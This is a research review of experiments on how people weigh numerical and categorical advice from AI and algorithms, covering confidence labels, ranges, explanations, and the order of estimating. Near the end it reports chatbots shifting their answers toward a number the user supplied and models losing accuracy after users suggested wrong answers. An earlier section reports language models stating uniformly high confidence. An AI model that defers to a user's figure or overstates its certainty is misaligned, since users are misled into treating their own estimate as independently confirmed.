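Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, tested coarsening in a task where people did have useful information. Online participants judged whether statements from Wikipedia were true and could search the web for evidence. The AI was OpenAI's GPT-4o without internet access. The researchers adjusted its probabilities so that, for example, about 70% of the statements given a 70% chance of being true were true.

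In the first stage, 1,501 people each saw the AI's exact probability for 30 statements. The researchers used the results to estimate a curve of how often people are right at each probability. The shape of this curve determines whether replacing exact numbers with categories can help. For example, if people are right about 70% of the time when the AI's probability is 70%, and 88% of the time when it is 90%, their average accuracy on an equal mix of such statements is 79%. If they are right only 78% of the time when the AI's probability is 80%, replacing both figures with 80% lowers their accuracy by one point. When the curve bends upwards like this, exact numbers are always at least as good as categories.

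The estimated curve bent upwards only slightly, so a few categories should have done almost as well as exact figures. The researchers chose three, which they compared to the colours of a traffic light. In the second stage, people saw the average probability for the category instead of the AI's exact figure. For instance, they saw 57% for every statement the AI had put between 40% and 68%.

Each participant in the second stage judged eight statements under each of five arrangements, for a total of 80,000 judgments. People were right 72.3% of the time with the exact probability, 72.5% with the three categories and 68.9% without AI advice. The difference between the exact probability and the categories could easily be due to chance. People also took about the same time with both, with a difference of only about a tenth of a second per statement.

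These participants also gave the AI too little weight. When it was confident, they would have done better to follow it than to decide for themselves. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this mainly to people's overconfidence in their own information. For example, 29% of the statements that first-stage participants rated as certainly false were true. A label is therefore not necessarily better than a number when people underweight the AI.

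The two experiments may disagree because they differed in what people could add to the AI's advice. When the AI was at 50%, no better than a coin toss, the fact-checkers were right 62% of the time. They needed to follow the AI on some statements and rely on their own research on others. Agarwal and colleagues calculate that a two-category signal would have been best if the aim had been simply to make people follow the AI. In the loan experiment, following the AI was the same as being accurate.

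Other differences between the two tasks could also matter. The loan label had two categories, while the fact-checking signal had three. The loan task used specialists, and the fact-checking task used members of the public. The loan specialists saw a message containing "yes" or "no", but the fact-checkers saw a percentage in every condition because the researchers wanted to avoid effects of wording. The fact-checking result is therefore good evidence that rounding a number to one of three values does little harm, but it doesn't show what would have happened with the words "likely true" or a green light.

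Agarwal and colleagues also found that accuracy was higher than with either format when the AI decided the cases it was confident about and people decided the rest. Accuracy was 74.9% when people saw the AI's exact probability for the remaining cases and 74.7% when they did not. Dividing the cases between the AI and people therefore mattered more than the format of the advice.

Labels may become more useful for fact-checking as AI improves. The researchers estimated that if GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, replaced GPT-4o, the best combination of people and AI would be only negligibly more accurate than the AI alone. As people's own information loses value, fact-checking becomes more like the loan experiment, where a firm label helped. But the case for leaving the decision to the AI also becomes stronger, unless the law or something else requires a person to make it.

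In *Paternalistic Information Design*, Braghieri (2026) sets out the general limits of coarsening. A designer can sometimes choose categories that lead a biased person to the best action without losing any of the information's value. But bias is hardest to correct this way in the decisions where good information is most valuable. Braghieri applies the theory to medical reports and AI-assisted lending.

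### Labels that call for a closer look

A label can suggest closer review instead of a final decision. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two companies that buy mortgages from American lenders, have automated systems that sort applications into categories such as "approve", "refer" and "ineligible". A "refer" result can prompt a person to examine the application more closely.

*Algorithmic Advice, Human Review, and Shared Liability* (Yang, 2025) presents a theory in which starting a review takes effort, so advice helps most by showing when a review is worthwhile. The best label may then group cases that would otherwise be approved with cases that would be refused. For example, loans with scores of 45% and 55% might both be labelled "review", even though someone who had to decide immediately would refuse the first and approve the second.

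A label with a "review" category avoids one weakness of the two-category version. When a two-category label divides loans at 50%, scores of 51% and 99% lead to equally firm advice, although the first prediction is far less certain. A "review" category directs attention to the uncertain cases, where a person who can gather more evidence is most likely to improve on the AI, but it is of little use to someone who can't.

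### Words instead of numbers

A category can also be a phrase, such as "rather likely". In *Combining Forecasts From Advisors* (2024), Strueder and Windschitl compared numbers with phrases when people had two advisors. The advisors were human scouts, not AIs, but the experiment is useful because both kinds of forecast had 11 steps, from 0% to 100% for the numbers and from "entirely unlikely" to "entirely likely" for the phrases.

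In the first of two studies, 241 online participants estimated a tennis doubles team's chance of winning a match at an imaginary company retreat. They read one scout's forecast and made an estimate, then read a second scout's identical forecast and made another. In some cases each scout had watched a different player, and in others both scouts had watched both players. The company had paired the players at random, so one player's ability was unrelated to the other's.

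Strueder and Windschitl found that people moved closer to certainty after two verbal forecasts than after two numerical ones. When two advisors both say 70%, people tend to average the numbers and stay at 70%, but when both say "likely", people tend to treat the second forecast as extra support and conclude that the event is more than likely. Their study followed up a similar finding by Mislavsky and Gaertig (2022).

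The better response depends on whether the forecasts are based on separate evidence. If two advisors start from even odds and each reaches 70% from separate evidence, the combined evidence justifies about 84%. If they used the same evidence, the second forecast adds little and 70% is about right. Participants became more certain when the scouts had watched different players, and they made this distinction equally well with words and numbers. But words still pushed their estimates towards certainty in general. Someone who is told "likely" by two AIs that learned from much the same data could therefore become too confident.

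### Separating the format from the information

In the loan experiment, the label contained less information than the score and was also a yes-or-no message, so either difference could explain its advantage. Agarwal and colleagues reduced the information but kept the numbers. Strueder and Windschitl replaced numbers with words, but their advisors were human. None of the three studies varied the format of an AI's advice while keeping its information the same.

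Medical studies often can't compare labels with numbers because they show both together. In *Automated assessment of right ventricular systolic function from coronary angiograms*, three cardiologists and a medical student each reviewed 200 heart examinations, once alone and once with an AI's advice. The AI gave a risk score from 0 to 100 and a yes-or-no classification on the same screen, so any effect could come from either one.

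Persuasiveness is also hard to compare across the two formats, because a WOA of 0.4 for numbers isn't equivalent to a switch fraction of 0.4 for labels. In *Under what influence*, Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues list both kinds of measure and argue that researchers should also check whether advice leads to better decisions. The accuracy of the final decision is the most useful measure for comparing formats, because researchers can calculate it the same way for both.

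A small change to the fact-checking experiment could provide such a comparison. Everyone would get advice on the same three groups of statements and learn what share of each group is true. Some people would see the advice as 24%, 57% or 81%, as in the original, and others would see "likely false", "uncertain" or "likely true". Everyone would have the same information about each statement, so any difference in accuracy between people who saw numbers and people who saw labels would have to come from the format.

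## Do ranges, confidence statements and explanations change the pull?

An AI's valuation of $750,000 can come with a range of likely prices, a confidence statement or an explanation. Any of these could make people follow the AI more or less closely. Following it more closely improves people's estimates only when the AI is more accurate than they are, so an addition is most useful if it helps them tell when that is the case.

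### What a range adds

Suppose an AI values a flat at $750,000 and gives a 95% chance that the price is between $730,000 and $770,000. If its errors follow a bell curve, a 95% range extends about two spreads on either side of the best guess, so the AI's spread is about $10,000. As in the earlier examples, a buyer whose own valuations have a spread of $20,000 should give the AI a weight of about 0.8. If the range is $670,000 to $830,000 instead, the AI's spread is about $40,000 and the best weight is 0.2. A buyer who sees only the $750,000 can't tell these cases apart without knowing the AI's track record.

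People can also check their own estimate against a range. A buyer's estimate of $600,000 for the flat is outside both ranges, which is a reason to look for a mistake in the AI's data or in the buyer's own reasoning. But if the true price falls outside an AI's 95% ranges much more than 5% of the time, a buyer who takes those ranges literally will give the AI's advice too much weight.

### Points and ranges compared

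Gaertig and Simmons (2023), in *Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice That Is Accompanied*, report 12 experiments with 17,615 people. Most participants predicted sports results, such as the total points in an American football game, and then saw a best guess, usually from a statistical model. Some saw only the best guess, for example 45 points, while others also saw a range, for example a 75% chance that the total would be between 30 and 60 points.

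Two of the experiments measured the weight of advice (WOA). For football scores, it was 0.30 without a range and 0.32 with one, a difference that could be due to chance. For a forecast of American deaths from COVID-19, it was 0.48 without a range and 0.52 with one, a statistically significant difference. In the other ten experiments, people chose between their own prediction and the advisor's. The range made them more likely to choose the advisor's in nine of the ten, typically by a few percentage points.

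Relying more on the advice usually helped, because the models' guesses were more accurate than the participants'. But in one baseball experiment the advice was a random number, and people's own predictions were better. Adding a range still raised the share of predictions for which they chose the advice, from 31.1% to 35.4%. In another, some participants got good advice and others got random advice. Those given good advice chose it about 8 percentage points more often than those given random advice, but adding a range had about the same effect on both groups. Ranges therefore made people rely more on advice without making them better at telling good advice from bad.

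The average effect combines a decrease for some people and an increase for others. In the COVID-19 experiment, the range lowered WOA from 0.43 to 0.37 for people whose first estimate was inside it and raised WOA from 0.49 to 0.56 for people whose first estimate was outside it. Both changes can bring final estimates closer to the truth. For example, one forecast was 146,000 deaths, with a 95% chance of 140,000 to 158,000, and the actual figure was 152,870. With these average weights, someone who first said 155,000 would end at about 151,100 without the range and 151,700 with it. Someone who first said 170,000 would end at about 158,200 without it and 156,600 with it.

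The same response does harm when the range is worthless. In the baseball experiment with random advice, people whose own prediction was outside the range chose the advice 45.8% of the time without seeing the range and 58.8% after seeing it. They apparently took the range as evidence that they were wrong, though they had only disagreed with a random number. Gaertig and Simmons had not planned this comparison, but the pattern was similar in most of their experiments.

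### Do people notice how wide the range is?

In their last experiment, Gaertig and Simmons compared 75% and 95% ranges. Participants estimated how many of 100 people had given a certain answer in a survey, such as preferring politics to sports. They chose the advisor's guess 34.8% of the time when it came without a range, 40.6% with a 75% range and 40.8% with a 95% range.

The two ranges expressed the same amount of uncertainty, so this result doesn't show that people ignore uncertainty. For the question about politics, the advice gave a best guess of 56 with either a 75% chance that the answer was between 50 and 62 or a 95% chance that it was between 46 and 66. Both imply a standard deviation of about 5, so a careful reader would give them the same weight.

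The ranges were also too narrow. The researchers had set the advisor's guesses to be exactly right, 5 off or 11 off, and the mix meant that even the "95%" ranges contained the true answer only about three fifths of the time. Participants couldn't know this, and they rated the advice as slightly more accurate when it came with a range.

A better test keeps the model's best guess the same and changes the uncertainty shown with it. McGrath, Mehta and colleagues (2020), in *When Does Uncertainty Matter?*, did this with 95 people who estimated monthly rents in Cambridge, Massachusetts, before and after seeing a model's prediction. One group saw only the prediction. Each of the other groups also saw a curve the researchers had drawn by hand to show how likely each rent was: a narrow bell curve with a spread of $80, a wide one with a spread of $250, a lopsided curve or a curve with two peaks.

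The best response to the prediction depends on the curve. If someone's own estimates have a spread of $250 and their errors are unrelated to the prediction's, they should give the prediction a weight of about 0.9 with the narrow curve and 0.5 with the wide one. On the curve with two peaks, the marked prediction lay in the dip between them, where the rent was unlikely to be.

McGrath and colleagues found that people agreed with the model more when they saw a curve, whatever its width or shape. Each group had only about 19 people, so the experiment could have missed a moderate difference between the curves. The researchers also used the model's predictions as the true rents when they scored the answers, so anyone who moved closer to the model became more accurate by definition. The experiment therefore couldn't test whether the curves helped people correct errors.

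### Precise and round numbers

Even without a range, a figure of $14,873 may seem better informed than one of $15,000. *Precision of the anchor influences the amount of adjustment* (2008) reports five studies in which people adjusted less from precise anchors than from round ones. It suggests that a precise number makes people think on a finer scale. For example, someone who adjusts from $15,000 in five steps of $1,000 moves $5,000, while someone who adjusts from $14,873 in five steps of $100 moves only $500.

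Another possibility is that people treat precision as a sign of knowledge. In conversation, people usually avoid giving more detail than they can support, so listeners may take a price of $29.75 as calculated and $30 as a rough guess. Zhang and Schwarz (2013) found that precise numbers pulled estimates harder only when they came from a person who could be expected to follow this convention, and not when they came from an automated procedure. A finer mental scale can't be the whole explanation, since it should have the same effect whatever the source.

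Loschelder (2020), in *How numeric advice precision affects advice taking*, tested how the precision of advice affected its use by 195 people. They tended to use advice more when it was more precise, and there was no sign that excessive precision backfired. They also used advice more when they thought it was of higher quality, and this perceived quality statistically accounted for the effect of precision. The result fits the idea that people take precision as a sign of knowledge, but the experiment did not vary perceived quality directly.

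Software can print any number of digits however inaccurate the model is, so people have good reason to ignore the last digits of a valuation model's output. Zhang and Schwarz's result suggests that they may do so. But people talk to chatbots much as they talk to each other, so they might find a chatbot's $749,870 more convincing than its $750,000. These experiments predate ChatGPT and can't establish whether they do.

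### Advice that changes only confidence

Advice close to a person's own estimate can raise their confidence without changing the estimate, and WOA does not measure this change in confidence. In *The Bad Thing About Good Advice*, Soll, Palley and Rader (2022) therefore distinguish a person's best guess from the probabilities they assign to all possible answers. They propose a measure, the influence of advice, that reflects changes in both.

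In experiments for *The Bad Thing About Good Advice*, people became significantly more confident when a high-quality advisor largely agreed with their first opinion, but their best guesses and accuracy barely changed.

Some of the extra confidence can be justified. Suppose a buyer's valuation and an AI's valuation each have errors with a spread of $20,000. If the two valuations match and their errors are unrelated, the spread around the shared figure is only about $14,100. If the errors have a correlation of 0.9, perhaps because both valuations rely on the same asking prices, the spread is about $19,500, so the agreement justifies almost no extra confidence.

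People also tend to be too confident before they get any advice, and Soll and colleagues found that agreement can make this worse. The best guess may be no less accurate than before, but a buyer who is too sure of it might not get a professional valuation.

To measure this effect, researchers can ask for a range as well as a best guess, both before and after the advice. A buyer might first estimate that a flat is worth $560,000 to $640,000, then give a range of $590,000 to $610,000 after an AI values it at $602,000. If their best guess is $600,000 both times, their WOA is 0, even though the advice has cut their range to a quarter of its original width.

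### Confident and hesitant advice

Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026), in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, tested what happens when an AI states how confident it is. They used multiple-choice logic puzzles, so their results may not carry over to numerical estimates. Each of 184 participants answered 20 puzzles, saw the answers of a simulated AI and could then change their own. The AI described itself as highly, moderately or slightly confident. It was right on half of the puzzles, while people in a pilot study had been right on about 26%.

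The researchers call the AI's confidence calibrated when it was highly confident and right, or slightly confident and wrong. Of the 20 puzzles, eight were calibrated and seven were miscalibrated, meaning the AI was highly confident and wrong, or slightly confident and right. The AI was moderately confident on the other five. Advice raised participants' accuracy by 20 percentage points on the calibrated puzzles and by 2 points on the miscalibrated ones.

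Fregosi and colleagues suggest that participants may have sensed when the AI's confidence did not match its accuracy. But following confident advice and resisting hesitant advice would be enough to explain the accuracy results. The researchers' score for automation bias, which rises when people give up correct answers for the AI's wrong ones, was 0.46 when the AI was highly confident and 0.14 when it was slightly confident. Their score for rejecting correct advice was 0.53 with high confidence and 5.96 with low confidence.

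Relying on the AI's stated confidence improves error correction when that confidence matches the AI's accuracy and worsens it otherwise. Confidence matched accuracy on only eight of the 15 puzzles with high or low confidence, so people would have lost little by ignoring it. The comparison between calibrated and miscalibrated puzzles is imperfect because everyone saw the same puzzles in the same order, and some may have been harder.

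No experiment appears to have measured how hedges such as "roughly" or "I'm not certain" affect the weight people give to a language model's numerical answers. *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026) reports a related experiment in which people judged whether to accept an AI's contributions. When the researchers hedged all the wrong contributions and none of the correct ones, acceptance of the wrong ones fell from 59% to 34%, and acceptance of the correct ones did not change significantly. This improvement depended on the researchers already knowing which contributions were wrong.

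In another condition, the hedges depended on the AI's own uncertainty and appeared in 29 wrong contributions and 13 correct ones. Acceptance of the wrong ones fell from 57% to 41%, which could be due to chance, and acceptance of the correct ones fell from 87% to 49%. Someone who judged each of these contributions once would accept about five fewer of each kind. The hedges made people more sceptical but didn't clearly improve their judgment.

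Language models' stated confidence is often a poor guide to whether their answers are right. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) found that most models' hedges were poorly calibrated by default, and that improving them took explicit instructions or extra training. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) describes a 2023 study in which models' stated confidence averaged 94%, regardless of how good their explanations were. If an AI claims about 94% confidence in every valuation, a buyer can't tell from that figure which ones to doubt.

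### Explanations

An explanation could help people correct a number by showing what it depends on, but it could also make them trust a faulty number more. People who saw the formula behind the apartment-pricing model in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* stayed closer to its inflated prices in several experiments.

Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*, tested explanations with 236 people who estimated Dutch house prices. Some participants saw counterfactuals, which showed what changes to a house would lower the AI's prediction by €50,000. A point counterfactual might give a living area of 95 square metres instead of the actual 120, while an interval counterfactual might give 90 to 100. These intervals cover a house's features, not its price, so they don't show how uncertain the prediction is. Other participants saw scores for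 how much each feature mattered, or no explanation.

For the first 20 houses, participants saw the AI's prediction and estimated the true price, then learned the answer. Those shown interval counterfactuals came closer to the true price than those shown no explanation. This could mean that they corrected the AI's errors better, or only that they stayed closer to its predictions. The researchers did not collect initial estimates, so WOA can't be used to separate these possibilities.

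Participants then guessed what the AI would predict for 20 other houses, and none of the explanations made their guesses significantly more accurate. People who can't anticipate a model's predictions may also struggle to anticipate its mistakes.

In the last phase, participants saw the features of 30 more houses and chose whether to rely on the AI's estimate or their own. When all ten features were visible, those who had seen interval counterfactuals chose the AI more often than those who had seen no explanation. When three features were hidden, all groups chose the AI most of the time, with no significant difference between them.

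Choosing the AI was probably wise, because people tended to make larger errors when they relied on themselves. But Röber and colleagues did not vary the AI's accuracy, and they acknowledge that doing so is necessary to find out whether the extra trust was warranted. They also call interval explanations superior to the other kinds, although they found no significant differences in how close people came to the true price.

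### Can AI protect people from another number?

An earlier study, *Overcoming Anchoring Bias* (Haag, Stingl and colleagues, 2023), looked at the pull of a seller's asking price. Participants estimated fair prices for six used cars advertised in Germany. Some saw an AI's rating of the asking price as a traffic light, a label like the coarsened credit scores in the loan experiment. Green meant the asking price was within 10% of the AI's valuation, yellow meant within 20%, and red meant a larger gap. Others saw a chart of how the car's features affected the AI's valuation, and some saw both the light and the chart.

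The researchers measured how far people's estimates were from the asking price. The table shows how this distance differed from that of people without any help:

| Help from the AI | Green-light cars | Red-light cars |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic light | €1,917 closer | €459 further away |
| Traffic light and chart | €2,659 closer | €114 further away |
| Chart only | €714 closer | €1,011 closer |

Haag and colleagues conclude that the traffic light reduced anchoring on unfair prices, but they base this on comparing red-light cars with green-light cars. Most of the difference comes from the green light, which drew people towards the asking price. This was sensible, because a green light meant that the asking price was about right. For red-light cars, the differences of €459 and €114 are small enough to be due to chance. The experiment therefore gives good evidence that people accept an AI's approval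 of a price, but little evidence that a warning reduces anchoring on an unfair one.

The AI's help also did not clearly make estimates more accurate. Average errors were €325 to €475 smaller with help than without it, but none of these differences was statistically significant. The researchers measured errors against the AI's own valuations of the cars rather than their sale prices.

A second experiment left out the asking prices. The chart then reduced the average error by €664, a result of borderline significance. For half of the cars, each participant also saw an advertisement for garages priced at €60,000, and estimates for these cars were about €1,000 higher on average. The chart had no detectable effect on estimates when the advertisement was on the screen.

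## Does making one's own estimate first reduce the pull?

A property website can show an AI's valuation next to each flat before buyers have made their own estimate. Or it can ask buyers for an estimate first, then show the valuation and let them revise. Researchers often expect the second order to protect buyers from a wrong valuation, because buyers can compare it with their own estimate.

Estimating before seeing the AI's advice is hard to compare with seeing the advice first, because calculating the weight of advice (WOA) requires an initial estimate. If a buyer sees the AI's estimate of $750,000 and then estimates $660,000, nobody can tell what they would have estimated without the AI. Guo and colleagues' method of separating the causes of poor reliance also requires an initial estimate.

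Researchers therefore compare groups. If buyers who see no valuation average $600,000 and buyers who first see a valuation of $750,000 average $660,000, the valuation has moved the group's average 40% of the way toward it. Comparing averages doesn't work if the advice matches the average unaided estimate, because the average could then stay the same whether everyone adopts the advice or ignores it. In that case, researchers can count how many estimates are close to the advice, or compare the groups' accuracy.

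### Pushing away from good advice

In five studies, Rader, Soll and Larrick (2015, *Pushing away from representative advice*) compared people who saw advice before estimating with people who made their own estimate first. When the advice was a typical estimate, those who saw it first gave fewer answers close to it.

The Association for Psychological Science's *Some Advice on Advice* describes one of these studies, in which 605 people guessed a person's age from a photograph. They could earn a small bonus for coming within three years of the correct age. Half received advice before they saw the photograph, and the others guessed first, then received the advice and could revise their guess. Both groups believed the advice was another participant's answer, but it was the median guess of a separate group.

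People who saw the advice first tended to settle slightly above or below it. The insufficient adjustment theory predicts that they would stay at the advice, because a typical guess is already plausible.

Suppose people are estimating someone's age and the advice is 40. Someone who has already guessed 41 may take this as confirmation and settle on 40. Of two people who see the advice first, one may notice grey hair and say 43, while the other notices smooth skin and says 37. Their average is 40, so a comparison of averages would not show that both pushed away from the advice. Anchoring experiments usually compare a high number with a low one, which would not show it either. In their fifth study, Rader and colleagues used classic anchoring procedures with a median as the anchor, and people also pushed away from it.

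People who saw the advice before making their own estimate trusted it less, which seems to be why it influenced them less. In the second study, this lower trust statistically accounted for the effect. In the third, people who saw the advice first were more likely to judge it unfavourably and to look for further clues. One likely reason for the lower trust is that advice can't confirm an estimate a person hasn't made yet.

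Extreme advice had a different effect in an experiment with 1,232 people, some of whom received unusually high or low age guesses, such as 20 or 60 for a man of 40. Those who saw such advice first moved towards it, which made them less accurate. People who estimated first were more accurate with both good and bad advice, though people in either order were more accurate than those without advice.

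For quantities, estimating first weakens the pull of extreme numbers and strengthens the pull of typical ones. Both changes would help someone whose AI is usually about right but occasionally far off. However, the participants thought their advice came from another person, and they might not move their estimates away from an algorithm's number in the same way.

### Does expecting advice change the first estimate?

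Participants in judge-advisor experiments usually know that advice is coming, so they might make a careless first guess and give it up easily. That would make WOA higher than when advice comes as a surprise.

In five experiments, psychologists tested whether expecting advice changes people's first estimates of quantities such as the carbon footprints of products. The advice supposedly came from earlier participants. In one experiment, with 292 people, those who did not expect advice made more extreme and more scattered first estimates than those who did. The other four showed no consistent difference.

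Expecting advice had at most a small effect on how much weight people gave it (WOA). In two of five experiments, people learned before each question whether their chance of getting advice was 80% or 20%. WOA was higher when the chance was 80%, by about 0.05 in one experiment and 0.02 in the other. The other three experiments gave different groups different expectations and found no overall difference in WOA. None of the five showed a clear effect on how much the advice improved accuracy. Telling people in judge-advisor experiments that advice is coming therefore probably doesn't exaggerate the pull of numerical advice much.

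### Risk estimates and flags

Experiments with algorithms have produced conflicting results about whether estimating first matters. In *The Impact of Algorithmic Risk Assessments on Human Predictions*, Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton (2021) compared showing the algorithm's prediction before and after participants made their own estimate. The participants were online workers, who predicted re-arrest with both a probability and a yes-or-no answer. Guo and colleagues later reanalysed this experiment.

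People who made their own prediction first gave revised probabilities significantly closer to the algorithm's than people who saw the algorithm's probability first. The researchers had expected that people who saw it first might anchor on it. The result resembles the push-away effect, but the researchers did not test that explanation. Accuracy was nearly identical in the two groups. In an earlier experiment by Green and Chen, people who recorded their own risk estimates first became slightly more accurate.

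The result about closeness applies to quantities. After seeing the algorithm's probability, people changed their own probabilities substantially but rarely switched their yes-or-no predictions. They also often predicted an arrest when they had put its probability well below 50%, so researchers can't infer people's yes-or-no predictions by applying a 50% cutoff to their estimates.

Estimating first had the opposite effect for labels in *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022). Nineteen veterinary radiologists examined 40 X-rays of dogs and reported which of 33 possible findings were present. The AI displayed a probability for each finding, with a red flag if the probability was at least 60%. Eleven radiologists saw this information from the start, and eight saw it only after making a provisional diagnosis.

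The radiologists' final diagnoses matched the AI's on 91% of findings when they saw its advice from the start and on 89% when they diagnosed first. Both figures are high partly because most findings were absent, and both the radiologists and the AI usually reported them as absent. The difference was larger for findings the AI had flagged. The radiologists reported 71% of these when they saw the advice from the start and 65% when they diagnosed first. Those who diagnosed first changed only 5% of the diagnoses on which they disagreed with the AI.

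Diagnosing first made the radiologists less likely to follow the AI's advice, whether it was good or bad. On findings that experts usually agree about, it raised their accuracy from 62% to 66% when the AI was wrong and lowered it from 96% to 94% when the AI was right. Overall accuracy was 90% for those who diagnosed first and 91% for the others, a difference that could be due to chance. Both groups took just over three minutes per image on average, so extra time probably doesn't explain the results. In other studies, time did matter. It reduced agreement with wrong predictions in Rastogi and colleagues' experiments and was associated with giving the AI less weight in the pathology experiment.

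The red flag affected radiologists' reports separately from the AI's probability. Among radiologists who saw the AI's advice from the start, the share who reported a finding rose from 20% when the probability was just below the flag's 60% threshold to 48% when it was just above. Among those who diagnosed first, the share rose from 25% to 40%. The probabilities just below and just above the threshold were almost the same, so most of the increase must come from the flag.

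The results of these two experiments may differ because people can revise a probability slightly, whereas changing a diagnosis means admitting that the first one was wrong. The difference may also come from the participants, since the online workers typically spent about ten seconds on a case, while the radiologists were judging X-rays as they do in their work. No experiment here compares estimating first with seeing the advice first for both numbers and labels while keeping everything else the same.

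### Giving advice only when it is likely to help

If people estimate first, an AI system can use their estimate to decide whether to show its own. *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (Noti and Chen, 2022) describes such a system for predicting whether defendants would break the terms of their pretrial release. A risk-assessment algorithm estimated the probability, and a second model predicted whether that estimate would be more accurate than the person's. The second model was trained on 6,250 predictions that people had made in an earlier experiment.

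Noti and Chen tested this with 1,096 online workers, who each estimated the risk for 50 defendants on a scale from 0% to 100%. All participants estimated first, but different groups saw the algorithm's estimate at different times:

| When people saw the algorithm's estimate | Average error (percentage points) | Quadratic score | WOA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 44.0 | 0.719 | – |
| Always | 42.2 | 0.770 | 0.32 |
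| At random | 42.2 | 0.755 | 0.77 |
| When the system expected it to help | 37.8 | 0.781 | 0.81 |
| Only when it was in fact more accurate | 34.7 | 0.825 | 0.79 |

The last row is an upper limit that no real system could reach, because the researchers used the known outcomes to decide when to show the advice. The errors are large because each outcome counts as 0% or 100%. An estimate of 30% is off by 30 points if the defendant complies and by 70 if they don't.

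The average error makes selective advice look better than it was, because it can be lower for estimates that are too low. For a defendant with a true risk of 30%, an estimate of 30% has an expected error of 42 points, while an estimate of 0% has an expected error of 30 points. The quadratic score, which is 1 minus the squared error (with percentages written as fractions), avoids this problem. In the same example, it averages 0.79 for the estimate of 30% and 0.70 for the estimate of 0%.

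Selective advice was still significantly better than constant advice on the quadratic score, but only by 0.011. The algorithm alone scored about 0.80, better than people with either kind of advice. Selective advice also changed which mistakes people made. If estimates above 30% count as predictions of a violation, people with selective advice wrongly predicted one for 23% of compliant defendants, compared with 38% for people with constant advice. But people with selective advice missed more of the actual violations, 51% compared with 42%.

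People gave much more weight to advice that they saw only some of the time. Among those who saw it at random, people who received it less often tended to give it more weight, which Noti and Chen call a scarcity effect. The experiment doesn't show how much of the gap in weight between 0.32 and roughly 0.8 comes from scarcity. But people gave high weight to randomly timed advice, so they can respond strongly even when nobody has selected the advice for its usefulness. If a selective system chose badly, its rare mistakes could have a large effect.

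Constant advice also changed people's first estimates. People who never saw the algorithm's estimates put the risk at zero 10.5% of the time, and these predictions were more accurate than their other predictions. The algorithm never predicted zero, and people who always saw its estimates almost stopped predicting zero. With selective advice, people still predicted zero 11% of the time. So after enough cases, an estimate a person makes before seeing the AI's number may no longer be independent of the AI.

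### Learning from earlier advice

Advice can also improve people's first estimates on later questions. *Learning Processes in the Judge–Advisor System* (Schultze, Stern and Schulz-Hardt, 2025) reports three experiments on this. In the first, 189 students estimated distances between European capitals, making two estimates of each. They estimated 10 distances without advice and then another 20, for which some of them received earlier participants' estimates.

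In the second part, the final estimates of students without advice were off by 71% on average. Students with advice were off by 47% on their first estimates and 43% on their final ones. They therefore had 23 of their 28 percentage points of advantage before they saw advice about the distance they were estimating. The researchers think students noticed that their estimates were generally higher or lower than their advisors' and adjusted later ones to match.

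Students who received no advice were no more accurate on their second estimate of a distance than on their first, so a second attempt alone is unlikely to explain most of the benefit here. It may not explain why people who estimated first did better in Rader and colleagues' experiments either.

In the third experiment, some students received estimates from the most accurate of 76 earlier participants, and the average error of their first estimates fell from about 62% to 34%. Others received estimates from the least accurate participant, and their error rose from about 61% to 66%, a change that could be due to chance. Students benefited from the good advisor whether or not they knew the advisor's rank. Across the three experiments, learning accounted for at least three quarters of the total benefit of good advice.

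These experiments used quantities and human advisors, but the result matters for how researchers measure an AI's influence. Suppose an AI's valuations of flats are all 10% too high, and a buyer has learned from them to expect higher prices. The buyer now estimates $640,000 for a flat they would once have valued at $600,000. They then see the AI's valuation of $660,000 and keep their estimate. Their WOA is 0, although the AI's earlier valuations had already raised their estimate by $40,000.

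### Warnings about AI error

People can also learn to repeat an AI's mistakes, and a warning may reduce this. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) tested warnings in three experiments. Participants labelled pictures of invented tissue samples as showing a disease or not, which depended on the proportion of dark and light cells. An AI that made systematic mistakes suggested a label for each of the first 60 samples. Participants then labelled 25 more without it.

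In the first experiment, one group read that the AI was wrong 20% of the time and another read that it was right 80% of the time. The two statements mean the same thing, but people who read the error rate were less likely to follow wrong suggestions or to repeat the AI's bias later. In the second experiment, a general warning that AI can be wrong or biased also reduced how much of the bias people picked up.

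The third experiment added a group that worked without the AI throughout. People with the AI made more errors than this group, even though the warning gave them some protection. People could do the task well alone, so a faulty AI could do little to help them.

Students in the distance experiment showed no clear harm from the worst advisor, but people in this study picked up the AI's bias, perhaps because the AI was usually right and so easier to trust. The worst advisor was often wildly wrong. The tasks also differed, so this explanation is only a guess.

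A warning that advice is "wrong 20% of the time" makes sense for a diagnosis but not for a valuation, since almost every valuation is wrong by some amount. A warning about numerical advice could instead give the usual size and direction of the error, but Vicente and Matute's experiments don't show whether people would correct for it.

### When a chatbot sees the user's estimate

A buyer who has followed the advice to estimate first may type to a chatbot, "I think this flat is worth about $600,000. What do you think?" The buyer's number may then pull the chatbot's estimate toward it, which can't happen with a fixed valuation on a website.

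Suppose the chatbot would have said $750,000 on its own, but the user's number draws it halfway, to $675,000. A buyer who moves 40% of the way towards that figure ends at $630,000 instead of $660,000. More generally, if k is the share of the distance that the chatbot moves towards the user's number, then:

weight on the chatbot's independent estimate = WOA × (1 − k)

In the example this is 0.4 × 0.5, or 0.2. A researcher who saw only the conversation would still calculate a WOA of 0.4.

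The chatbot's answer also looks more like confirmation than it should. The gap between the two valuations has shrunk from $150,000 to $75,000, although the buyer has no new evidence for the lower figure. If the buyer becomes more confident because the two numbers are closer, part of that confidence comes from hearing their own estimate repeated.

People do the same to human advisors. *The inclusion of anchors when seeking advice* (Reif, Larrick and Soll, 2024) found that people who ask for quantitative advice mention their own number 20% to 50% of the time. Those who do gain less from averaging their estimate with the advisor's, because the two estimates share some errors. In two experiments with 2,109 people, *What's Accessible Is Expressible* (Reif, Larrick and Soll, 2025) found that the more people had engaged with a decision before asking for advice, the more likely they were to reveal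 their own view. Thinking first can therefore make the advice less independent.

A number suggested by a user can affect a language model's answer. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) describes tests in which models answered probability problems after the user had suggested a wrong answer, sometimes with a faulty argument for it. Every model became less accurate. These problems have exact numerical answers, so the result does not show how far a user's wrong number would pull a valuation or a forecast.

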